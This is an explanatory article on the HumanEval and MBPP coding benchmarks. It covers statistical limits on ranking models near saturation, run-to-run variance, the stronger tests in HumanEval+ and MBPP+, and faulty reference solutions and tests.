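OpenAI published HumanEval scores for its new models until mid-2025. In July 2025 it announced that it would stop adding models and results to the table in *simple evals*. It kept reference code there for only three benchmarks, on health questions, web browsing and short factual questions. The GPT-5 scores from December 2025 come from outside researchers who were studying prompts, not comparing the strongest models.

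Other researchers no longer treated HumanEval and MBPP as tests of strong models. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance call HumanEval saturated and MBPP close to it, and give this as a reason for building a benchmark of web-development projects. Arimbur used both benchmarks in 2026 but acknowledged that they are relatively easy by 2025 standards.

HumanEval and MBPP remain in use for models that still score far below the maximum, and developers of base models use them most regularly. *daVinci-LLM*, from March 2026, tracks a 3-billion-parameter model on 19 benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP, every 5,000 training steps. Its scores on the general-knowledge tests flattened within the first trillion tokens of training text, while its code and science scores kept rising, so HumanEval and MBPP could still show whether further training was helping.

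The final comparison in that paper covers eight base models with 2.4 to 7 billion parameters, which score from 16.8% to 71.5% on HumanEval and from 23.2% to 67.8% on MBPP. Gaps this wide are easy to see even with HumanEval's 164 problems. But the models rank differently on the two benchmarks. Qwen 3.5, with 4 billion parameters, came first on HumanEval and fourth on MBPP, where it scored 16.4 points below the older Qwen 3 of the same size. A developer's conclusion about which model writes better code could therefore depend on which benchmark they report.

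HumanEval is also used to test small models built for a particular language or country. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tests an Italian model with 16 billion parameters. The model solved 45.2% of HumanEval with one program per problem (pass@1) and far more when it had eight tries. It beat the other Italian models but not Qwen3-4B or OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. The gap between one try and eight suggests that the model could often write a correct program but not reliably, which pass@1 alone would not show.

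Researchers also use the benchmarks to test new kinds of model, such as diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of placeholders and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *AnCoder*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) adapted a small left-to-right model, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, into a diffusion model for code and trained it to fill in structurally important words first. Their best version solved 5.45% of HumanEval and 9.10% of MBPP, compared with 3.29% and 6.34% for a standard diffusion model of the same size.

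At such low scores, the problems are nearly too hard to be useful, which is the opposite of saturation. Xue and colleagues generated 20 programs for each HumanEval problem to detect small differences. They also measured the share of programs that were valid Python, whether or not they were correct. It was 65.6% for the standard diffusion model and 74.7% for their own.

They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B on HumanEval and got 26.8%, compared with a published score of 30.5%. This gap is larger than the improvement they report for their diffusion model, so only comparisons within one set-up can support a claim of that size.

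Prompt studies that test strong models are the least suitable current use of these benchmarks. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (September 2026) studies how required formats, assigned roles and urgent wording affect the code that models write. It uses HumanEval+ and takes one greedy program per problem. The extra tests in HumanEval+ lower strong models' scores, which leaves more room for a difference to show. On the original tests, a change of prompt could move GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 27 points but GPT-5's by less than two, and a difference that small could come from a few odd problems as easily as from the prompt.

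Both benchmarks remain in use partly because they are cheap to run. Arimbur spent less than 20 dollars on the two Gemini models for the whole study, including trial runs, and used a free service for the other five models. Independent researchers can afford that, and can compare their results with scores going back to 2021 if the set-ups match.

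## Why scores near the maximum cannot rank models

The highest HumanEval scores are very close together. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 160 of the 164 problems in 2024, and LLMDebugger, an assisted system using o1, solved 163. That three-problem gap could reflect a real difference in skill, or luck in which problems OpenAI wrote and which programs the models produced. Near 100%, the gap needed to make luck an unlikely explanation is often larger than the distance between the lower score and a perfect one.

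### The margin of error on 164 problems

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth about 0.61 percentage points, so a reported gain of one point means one or two more problems solved.

The 164 problems stand in for a much larger set of similar problems that OpenAI could have written, and a different 164 would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates the typical size of this error, the standard error, as

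standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times with new problems, about 95% of such intervals should contain the model's true success rate. HumanEval's margins are:

| Score | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Room left below 100% (points) |
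|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | ±7.7 | 50 |
| 90% | 2.3 | ±4.6 | 10 |
| 97% | 1.3 | ±2.6 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.8 | ±1.5 | 1 |

As scores rise, the margin of error shrinks, but the distance to a perfect score shrinks faster, so strong models become harder to separate. A perfect model is 4.3 standard errors above one that scores 90%, but only 2.3 above one that scores 97% and 1.3 above one that scores 99%.

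These margins apply to one score. The margin for the gap between two scores is larger, because both contain error. For two independent scores, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, is one of the few that print margins for HumanEval:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 92.0 ± 4.2
- GPT-4o: 90.2 ± 4.5
- Llama 3 405B: 89.0 ± 4.8
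- GPT-4: 86.6 ± 5.2
- Nemotron 4 340B: 73.2 ± 6.8

On HumanEval, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 is 5.4 points, which is within its margin of error of 6.7. By this method, HumanEval could not separate any of the first four models from each other, but it could separate all of them from Nemotron. On a checked set of 378 MBPP problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4 by 6.9 points with a margin of error of 4.8, a significant difference.

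The formula becomes unreliable close to 100%. A perfect score makes p(1 − p) zero, so the interval has no width, as if the model were known to be perfect (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*; the CLT is the central limit theorem, the result behind the formula). On HumanEval, the interval runs past 100% for any score from 161 to 163. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true success rates and found that, with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

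They recommend the Wilson interval, an older method that stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian equivalent. For a model that solves all 164 problems, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%. For one that solves 163, it runs from 96.6% to 99.9%, whereas the usual formula gives 98.2% to 100.6%.

### Comparing two models problem by problem

Separate confidence intervals for two models' scores don't account for the fact that both models are usually tested on the same problems. A problem that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so part of the random variation from the choice of problems affects both scores equally and cancels out in the difference between them. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two models' results on each problem.

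The sign test counts only the problems that one model solves and the other fails, because the rest affect both scores equally. It assumes that the models are equally good, so each of these problems is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

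Suppose the models disagree on six problems and the same model solves all six. The chance that six coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031, so the difference is significant. With five problems, the chance is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, so it isn't. The test counts both directions, because either model could have turned out ahead. If the better model also fails some problems that the other solves, it needs a larger lead:

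| Problems only the weaker model solves | Problems only the better model must solve | p-value | Smallest significant gap on HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.035 | 7.9 |

A gap of fewer than six problems can therefore never be significant in a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 151 problems and GPT-4o solved 148 (see the table in the previous section), so the difference between them could not have been significant, however their results differed on individual problems.

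If a model solves 159 of HumanEval's 164 problems (97.0%), no rival can beat it significantly in a single run, because even a perfect score would be only five problems higher. If it solves 158, a rival needs a perfect score to beat it significantly. o1-mini passed this cut-off in 2024 with 160. Its nine-problem lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is significant even in the least favourable case, where 13 problems are solved only by o1-mini and 4 only by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p = 0.049), though the two scores may come from different set-ups. A single run could therefore still show that o1-mini was better than earlier models, but not that any later model was better than o1-mini.

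The cut-off is always five problems below the highest achievable score, so it is a higher percentage on a longer test. On a test with 500 problems, it is 495, or 99.0%. Unsolvable problems lower the cut-off. If, hypothetically, three of HumanEval's problems had tests that rejected every correct program, the highest achievable score would be 161 and the cut-off would be 156, or 95.1%. Researchers have found faulty problems in HumanEval, which the next section covers.

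The cut-off also depends on which test is used. Miller's formula for paired differences approximates the distribution of chance results with a bell curve. For five disagreements that all favour one model, it gives a p-value of about 0.024, which would make the difference significant, while the sign test gives 0.0625. Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the two methods agree when there are many disagreements. With only five, the sign test is safer because it calculates the p-value exactly.

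In practice, significant gaps on HumanEval have been larger than the minimum of 3.7 points. In an earlier project, *Eval-Arena*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran the sign test on thousands of pairs of models. The smallest significant gap on HumanEval was 4.9 points, and the largest gap that was not significant was 9.8. Between these values, the result depends on how often the models disagree. The range was narrower on MBPP, from 3.7 to 5.8 points, because they used 378 problems, more than twice as many as on HumanEval.

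Wang, Gu and colleagues report that models of similar strength in that project always disagreed on more than about 20 problems. This is impossible near the maximum on HumanEval, because two models that each fail five problems can disagree on at most ten. In a later paper, Wang found that across more than 100,000 pairs, the variance of the difference between two models on a problem was about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. Two similar models therefore disagree on roughly p(1 − p) of the problems. On HumanEval, that is about 15 problems at 90% accuracy and about 5 at 97%, but a significant result requires at least 6.

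### Which problems still provide information

The sign test shows how many problems two models have to disagree on, but not which problems are likely to produce disagreements. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, answers this by giving each question its own difficulty. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the simplest version, which is also known as the Rasch model:

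chance of solving the problem = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, both measured in logits. When they are equal, the model has a one-half chance of solving the problem. Raising ability by one logit multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every problem.

A problem helps more to measure a model's ability when the model's chance of solving it, p, changes more with ability, and when a single pass or fail is less random. In the Rasch model, the slope of p against ability and the variance of a single result are both p(1 − p). The problem's information is the slope squared divided by the variance, so it is also p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of success, and falls towards zero when success or failure is almost certain. The same holds in richer item response models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*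 (2025) found that the most informative questions on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, were those close in difficulty to the model's ability.

The table shows how this works as models improve, using the three HumanEval problems for which Chen and colleagues published Codex's probabilities of passing. It starts from those probabilities, then raises the model's ability to 5.3 and 8.3 logits above Codex's. Each cell gives the probability of passing, with the problem's information in brackets.

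| Problem | Codex in 2021 | Ability 5.3 logits higher | Ability 8.3 logits higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 (0.090) | 0.999 (0.001) | 1.000 (0.000) |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 (0.141) | 0.976 (0.023) | 0.999 (0.001) |
| Decode a string | 0.005 (0.005) | 0.502 (0.250) | 0.953 (0.045) |
| Total information | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.046 |

For Codex, the list problems provide nearly all the information and the decoding problem about 2%. After the first rise in ability, the easy problems contribute almost nothing, but the decoding problem is at its most informative. Total information is slightly higher than at the start, even though the average chance of success has risen from 36% to 83%. A benchmark can stay useful as scores rise if it has problems near the new level of ability.

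After the second rise, the model usually solves the decoding problem too, and the total information falls to about a sixth of its previous value. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so it rises from 1.9 to 4.7 logits. Adding more easy problems would hardly help, because about 250 problems with a 0.999 chance of success provide as much information as one problem with an even chance. HumanEval has few hard problems that would still provide much information.

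The example shows the mechanism but isn't a forecast for real models, because the Rasch model makes strong assumptions. As *Lost in Benchmarks?* notes, it treats all problems as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. It also assumes that a better model has a better chance on every problem. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model to show that results on any two problems should be positively correlated, and treats problems that break this pattern as suspect.

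HumanEval mostly fits that assumption. *Eval-Arena* found that stronger models did worse than weaker ones on only 1.2% of HumanEval problems (two of them), compared with 4.0% of the MBPP set. But when Wang, Gu and colleagues tried item response models on their data, the rankings were no more stable and no more of the differences were significant. They suspect that results on most individual problems are too noisy.

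### How much a score changes between runs

The calculations so far have used one pass or fail per problem, but that result can change between runs. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, asked ChatGPT for five programs for each HumanEval problem at the default temperature of 1. For 65 problems (39.63%), at least one program passed every test and at least one passed none. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but did not remove it. They also checked 76 papers on code generation and found that only 21.1% took this variation into account.

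Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Agents are models that use tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran each model ten times with every combination of two sets of supporting software and two temperatures. The best and worst scores for each combination were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. At a temperature of 0, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same supporting software.

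Runs differ even at temperature 0 because the computers running the model vary slightly, for example in how they round numbers and group requests. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

The infrastructure that runs a benchmark can also cause errors. Anthropic found that infrastructure faults caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Its system shut down a task's container, the isolated environment in which the task runs, as soon as the container exceeded its allotted resources, even briefly. HumanEval's short functions need far fewer resources, so this problem is probably rarer there.

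### What repeated runs can and cannot restore

Repeating the test and averaging the results removes some of this noise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem / R) / N

N is the number of problems and R is the number of runs. Scores vary between problems because some are harder than others, and within a problem because the model's answers change from run to run. More runs reduce only the variance within a problem.

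One study tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs of a problem or failed all five in 79.7% of cases. Because results varied so little between runs, even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model with the most variable answers. In the resulting ranking, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate, including the top three models.

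Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. For a claim about new problems, the resulting interval is about half as wide as it should be, because repeated runs on one problem mostly give the same information. For a claim about only these 99 problems, the interval is about twice as wide as necessary, because it includes differences in difficulty as noise.

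Wang reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated runs. In his example of two models at 50% accuracy on HumanEval, the smallest significant gap is 11 points when their scores are compared separately. A paired comparison reduces it to 8 points, and a paired comparison averaged over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues calculated how far repeated runs can reduce the variance in one model's score, most of which comes from differences in problem difficulty. Wang measured the gap between two models on the same problems, where much of that variance cancels out and changes in the models' answers between runs account for more of the remainder. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, at which models repeat their answers more often. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about what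 programs do, Wang found that most of the noise came from differences between problems at a temperature of 0.2 and from changing answers at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make a score more precise. Miller gives an example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

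Near the maximum, how much repeated runs help depends on how a model's failures are distributed. Suppose two models always solve the same 159 HumanEval problems. On each of the other five, the first succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Their average scores are 160 and 163, the same as those of o1-mini and LLMDebugger. Ten runs would make it clear that the second model is better on those five problems. But a sign test across problems would still give p = 0.0625, because the models differ on only five. The extra runs would not establish that the second model is better at writing short functions in general.

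Suppose one model has a 3% chance of failing each problem and another has a 1% chance. A single run would rarely separate them, since they would fail about five and two problems. Over ten runs, they would fail about 49 and 16 times, spread over many problems, and the difference would be clear. Repeated runs can restore some of a benchmark's ability to separate strong models when they fail occasionally on many problems, but not when they differ on only a few.

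Real benchmarks differ in how consistent a model's results are from run to run. Zhou and colleagues found mostly consistent results, but *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found less consistency with a mid-range model, GLM-5.1. Over five runs of its 32 test cases, the model always passed 15, always failed one and gave mixed results on 16. Ouyang and colleagues found 65 HumanEval problems with results that changed between runs, but they used a 2023 model at a high temperature. A model that solves 97% of HumanEval must have far fewer such problems.

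Detecting small gaps also takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Halving the gap quadruples the runs needed, because noise falls with the square root of the number of runs. These figures apply to gains on the same 500 tasks. Wang criticizes studies that measure only the variation between runs, because they ignore the chance variation from the choice of problems.

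Whether to pay for more runs or more problems depends on their relative cost. For their LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeated runs become worthwhile once a new, checked problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating one program, and that five runs per problem would be best at about 88 times. They recommend two or three trial runs to measure the two kinds of variance, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

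## 2023 to 2024: Stronger tests and faulty problems

More runs and more problems reduce the noise in a score, but they don't correct for tests that accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. Google had already found both faults in MBPP in 2021. In 2023, Liu and colleagues looked for them in HumanEval. They built EvalPlus, software that adds tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to make HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems and about 80 times as many tests.

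### How EvalPlus makes new tests

EvalPlus generates test inputs automatically and gets the correct results by running a reference solution, so nobody has to work them out by hand. The procedure for each problem has four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, some of the existing test inputs and a request for inputs that might expose errors. Three versions of this prompt produce about 30 seed inputs. Because ChatGPT can read the solution, it can produce valid inputs even when the function expects something unusual, such as a palindrome.
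2. Software turns the seeds into about 1,000 more inputs within an hour, since ChatGPT would be too slow and expensive for this. It picks an input at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type, which Liu and colleagues call type-aware mutation. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, cuts or repeats part of a text, and removes, repeats or alters an item in a list. Each valid result joins the pool, so the software can change it again.
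3. An input contract filters out invalid inputs. This is a condition written in code, for example that a number must be above 0. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems. Without them, a program could fail on an input outside the problem's intended range.
4. The model's program and the reference solution both run on every input. The program passes only if all its results match, with a small tolerance for rounding in decimal numbers.

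An error in a reference solution would make correct programs fail, so Liu and colleagues rewrote and tested all of HumanEval's reference solutions. They also changed the time limit from three seconds for all of a problem's tests together to a separate limit for each test. HumanEval+ allows each test 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer, so a correct but very slow program can fail.

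The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The Codex paper gives HumanEval's original average as 7.7. The 9.6 figure is probably higher because the tests for four simple problems, such as adding two numbers, compare the program with the reference solution on more than 100 random inputs. Liu and colleagues count an average of 7.3 without these random checks, so OpenAI probably left most of them out of its count.

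Most of the new tests are redundant. Liu and colleagues made a small version of HumanEval+ with 16.1 tests per problem, on which GPT-4 scored 78.0%, compared with 76.2% on the full set. Among the selection methods they tried, choosing tests that ran every branch of the reference solution left GPT-4 at 86.0%, close to its 88.4% on the original HumanEval. Choosing tests that had exposed wrong programs from other models lowered its score to 78.7%. This suggests that different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

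### What the extra tests changed

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions, and almost all scored lower on HumanEval+. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, a loss of 20 problems, and ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, a loss of 16. For both models, about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests failed the new ones.

One of these programs was ChatGPT's answer to problem 58, which asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorts the common elements, but then converts them to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order, and back to a list. It passed the original tests because small sets of small numbers often come out in ascending order. HumanEval+ adds a test in which both lists are [6, 8, 1]. The correct result is [1, 6, 8], but in the standard version of Python the program returns [8, 1, 6].

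Reading programs by hand catches fewer wrong ones than adding tests does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues examined HumanEval programs from six models by hand for *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) and found 19 wrong ones that had passed. One, from GPT-3.5, converts a number to another base but returns an empty string for 0 instead of "0". The HumanEval+ tests rejected about 60 programs from the same six models, or close versions of them, that had passed the original tests.

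EvalPlus later extended MBPP as well, creating MBPP+. In *Name of the Stack v2*, a report on the StarCoder2 models, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe MBPP+ as having 35 times as many tests as MBPP. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of how to train smaller models on the output of larger ones, gives a factor of about five. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because two of EvalPlus's creators also worked on the StarCoder2 report. MBPP+ also leaves out problems that EvalPlus considers badly formed. In early 2024 it had 399 of the 427 problems in Google's hand-checked set, and it now has 378.

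The table compares scores on the original and extended benchmarks. The 2023 scores come from Liu and colleagues, the early 2024 score from Lozhkov and colleagues, and the late 2024 scores from Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Period | HumanEval (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023 | 73.2 | 63.4 | – | – |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 2023 | 73.2 | 64.6 | – | – |
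| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 2023 | 71.3 | 67.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 88.4 | 76.2 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, base | Early 2024 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Late 2024 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | Late 2024 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 72.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Late 2024 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini | Late 2024 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 93.9 | 78.3 |

The open models WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama solved two and six more problems than ChatGPT, respectively, on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues emphasize that both models overtook ChatGPT, but a two-problem lead can't be statistically significant, and the six-problem lead is significant only if ChatGPT solved no problem that Phind-CodeLlama failed.

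The reversals appear only with greedy decoding. With sampling, WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind ChatGPT on both benchmarks and Phind-CodeLlama was ahead of it on both. The large drops show that HumanEval's scores were too high, but the small reversals are not enough evidence that it ranked these models wrongly.

Lozhkov and colleagues' results also suggest that stronger tests change scores more than rankings. Across the 13 base models they tested, scores fell by an average of about 6 points from HumanEval to HumanEval+ and about 10 points from MBPP to MBPP+. The models ranked in nearly the same order on HumanEval+ as on HumanEval. In the clearest change, Code Llama 7B fell from three problems ahead of StarCoder2-3B to three behind.

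### Wrong reference solutions in HumanEval

While rewriting HumanEval's reference solutions, Liu and colleagues found that 18 of the 164 originals (11%) were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

Problem 124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid, has one of the logic errors. The reference solution should reject a date if the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30. But Python evaluates "and" before "or", and the code lacks the brackets needed to change that, so it rejects a date if the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or if the day is above 30 in any month. It therefore treats 31 December 1999 as invalid.

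None of the original tests exposes this error, so a correct program passes them all. A problem can therefore be solvable even if its reference solution is wrong. But if EvalPlus had used this reference solution to generate new tests, correct programs would have started to fail.

The best HumanEval score is further evidence that few of the 18 defects blocked correct programs. The assisted system LLMDebugger solved 163 of the 164 problems on the original tests, so at most one problem is impossible to pass. But a program can pass without being correct. If a test expects a wrong result, a model can pass by reproducing the reference solution's error, perhaps because it saw that solution in training. The next section covers such leaks into training data.

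A later audit, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), found that the stronger tests also have faults. Farrag checked a collection of correct and buggy programs that other researchers had built from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Of the 164 HumanEval reference solutions, 17 failed the HumanEval+ tests. This is close to the 18 defects that Liu and colleagues found, but it does not independently confirm them, because the expected results in HumanEval+ come from Liu and colleagues' corrected solutions.

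The collection has 91 different MBPP reference solutions. Eight failed the stronger tests, and Farrag found inputs that broke three that had passed. For one of these three, the MBPP+ reference solution had the same defect.

Farrag then compared all 34 disputed programs in the collection with their written requirements:

- In 19 cases, the program was wrong, as the stronger tests or Farrag's own inputs had indicated.
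- In 8 cases, the requirement was too vague to settle what the program should do.
- In 4 cases, the program was correct although the collection labelled it as buggy.
- In 3 cases, the stronger tests themselves expected a wrong result.

Even so, the HumanEval+ tests were much better at rejecting buggy programs. Of the collection's 164 HumanEval programs labeled as buggy, 12 passed the original tests and 5 passed the HumanEval+ tests. Four of those five turned out to be correct.

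Errors can also enter when researchers reuse a benchmark. The collection's MBPP tests contained three checks per problem but never ran them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the checks, none of the buggy functions passed.

A fault can also depend on the software that runs the tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) combines HumanEval+ and MBPP+ into a set of 542 problems, but leaves out one from each because their reference solutions failed the tests in that study's software. Both problems involve decimal calculations, so a difference in rounding tolerance may be the cause.

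### Faults in MBPP

In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined both benchmarks before writing a harder one. They attributed 18.82% of GPT-4's errors on MBPP to faults in the benchmark. Unclear descriptions caused 10.59% of the errors, and missing constraints or wrong tests caused 8.23%. These percentages match 9 and 7 errors out of 85. If GPT-4 wrote one program for each of MBPP's usual 500 test problems, the faults lowered its score by about 3 percentage points.

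Their examples show several ways in which a capable model can fail:

- One problem asks for "the perimeter of a cylinder" without defining it. The tests expect twice the sum of the diameter and the height, which is the perimeter of the cylinder's rectangular side view. GPT-4 added the circumference to twice the height.
- Another asks for the product of the "non-repeated" elements of a list. The tests count each different number once. GPT-4 multiplied only the numbers that occur exactly once, which gives the same result in some of the tests but not in all.
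- A third asks for a function that finds lowercase words joined by an underscore. The tests expect the text "Found a match!", which the description doesn't mention.
- In a fourth, the tests call a function whose name has a spelling mistake, "rearange_string". GPT-4 wrote "rearrange_string", so the tests could not find the function.

GPT-4's answers suggest that its prompt did not include the tests. Google's original prompts included all three tests, which would have shown the model the misspelled name and the expected text. Including the tests therefore makes vague problems easier to solve.

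Dai and colleagues also found that both benchmarks contain a narrow mix of problems. In MBPP, 77% of the problems involve mathematics or lists. When they sorted the HumanEval problems by main challenge, 17.7% were basic tasks, such as simple text handling or arithmetic, and 20.1% mainly required knowledge of Python. The models they tested made far fewer errors on these two types than on the others, so more than a third of HumanEval does little to separate strong models. Only one problem contains irrelevant text that models must ignore, and only a few require special handling of unusual inputs.

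### Weak tests and wrong tests

Weak tests let wrong programs pass, which raises scores. Incorrect tests and vague problem descriptions make correct programs fail, which lowers the highest score a model can reach. A benchmark can have both faults, so a model that scores 90% may have passed some problems with wrong programs and failed others with correct ones.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
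|---|---|---|
| Too few tests | HumanEval problem 58 accepts a program that loses the sorted order | Too high |
| Wrong expected result or function name | MBPP's "rearange_string" | Lower ceiling |
| Vague description | MBPP's cylinder problem | Lower ceiling, unless the model guesses the intended meaning or sees the tests |
| Wrong reference solution that the tests don't expose | HumanEval problem 124 | No correct program fails |
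| Wrong reference solution used to generate tests | HumanEval problem 124, if EvalPlus had not corrected it | Lower ceiling |

Adding tests lowers scores and leaves more room for better models to score higher, while correcting wrong tests and vague descriptions raises scores, as Google found in 2021. EvalPlus added tests to MBPP and removed badly formed problems, so the difference between a model's MBPP and MBPP+ scores can understate the effect of the extra tests if the two scores cover different sets of problems.

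Yu and colleagues seem to have scored models on the same 378 problems for both MBPP and MBPP+. For example, o1-mini's 93.9% on MBPP corresponds to 355 problems solved, and its 78.3% on MBPP+ corresponds to 296. The 59-problem difference therefore comes from the extra tests.

Some of those 59 programs may be reasonable answers to an incomplete description. MBPP's short descriptions often don't cover unusual inputs. For such inputs, the expected result is whatever the reference solution returns, which a model can't work out from the description. HumanEval's docstrings are longer and usually include examples, which may be why the extra tests reduced o1-mini's score by only 7.4 points on HumanEval, compared with 15.6 on MBPP.

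### How much longer the stronger versions lasted

HumanEval+ initially made progress easier to see. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in late 2024, the HumanEval score rose from 88.4% to 90.2%, while the HumanEval+ score rose from 76.2% to 86.6%. The scores come from different studies, and EvalPlus has released several versions of its tests, so part of the gain may come from changes in the set-up.

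The advantage was smaller among the strongest models of late 2024. On HumanEval, o1-mini solved 12 more problems than GPT-4o, a statistically significant difference however the two models' failures overlapped. On HumanEval+, it solved only 7 more, which is significant only if GPT-4o solved at most one problem that o1-mini failed. The extra tests left more room above the best score, but they narrowed the gap between these two models by rejecting more of o1-mini's programs than of GPT-4o's.

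If a benchmark's life ends when a model passes 90%, the better tests in HumanEval+ added only months to HumanEval's life. GPT-4o passed 90% on HumanEval in 2024, and o1-mini passed 90% on HumanEval+ later that year.

Scores have risen little since then. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents in business software, also tested models on HumanEval+ with five attempts per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 145 problems (88.41%) on all five attempts and 159 (96.95%) on at least one. It solved the 14 problems that make up the difference between one and four times each, so its average score for a single attempt was between 90.1% and 95.2%. The upper figure is 5 points above o1-mini's score from two years earlier.

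HumanEval+ has lasted longer than HumanEval under the previous section's cut-off. o1-mini passed the cut-off of 159 problems on HumanEval in 2024, but GPT-5.4's average on HumanEval+ is below it. A better model could still show a significant lead, but only by solving nearly every problem. The cut-off is lower if some of the five problems that GPT-5.4 never solved are faulty.

MBPP+ scores are much further from 100%. The four strongest commercial models in the late 2024 comparison scored between 72.5% and 78.3%. In a related November 2026 result from Farrag's study, six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, repaired buggy programs. Their repairs passed the HumanEval+ tests 91.5% of the time but the MBPP+ tests only 68.0% of the time. Where Farrag had no usable MBPP+ tests and relied on the three original MBPP tests, 98.0% of repairs passed. The 68.0% figure can't be compared directly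 with benchmark scores, because it measures repairing programs rather than writing them and covers at most 31 problems.

Top models' similar scores in the 70s on MBPP+ could mean that the benchmark is still hard, or that its ceiling is well below 100%. If the ceiling is near 100%, the scores show stagnation, and a better model could still pull ahead. If it is around 80%, MBPP+ is close to saturated. Checking the failed programs against the written problem descriptions, as Farrag did for disputed programs, could show which is the case.

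Researchers still use HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to compare training methods. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (2025) reports pass@1 on HumanEval, HumanEval+, MBPP and MBPP+ with one greedy program per problem, and *MAD-OPD* runs MBPP+ with 16 random seeds. The extra tests are useful because they remove many false passes with little extra work. They do not make the problems harder, and a model that has memorized a correct solution from its training data will still pass.

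## 2021 to 2026: Benchmark problems in training data

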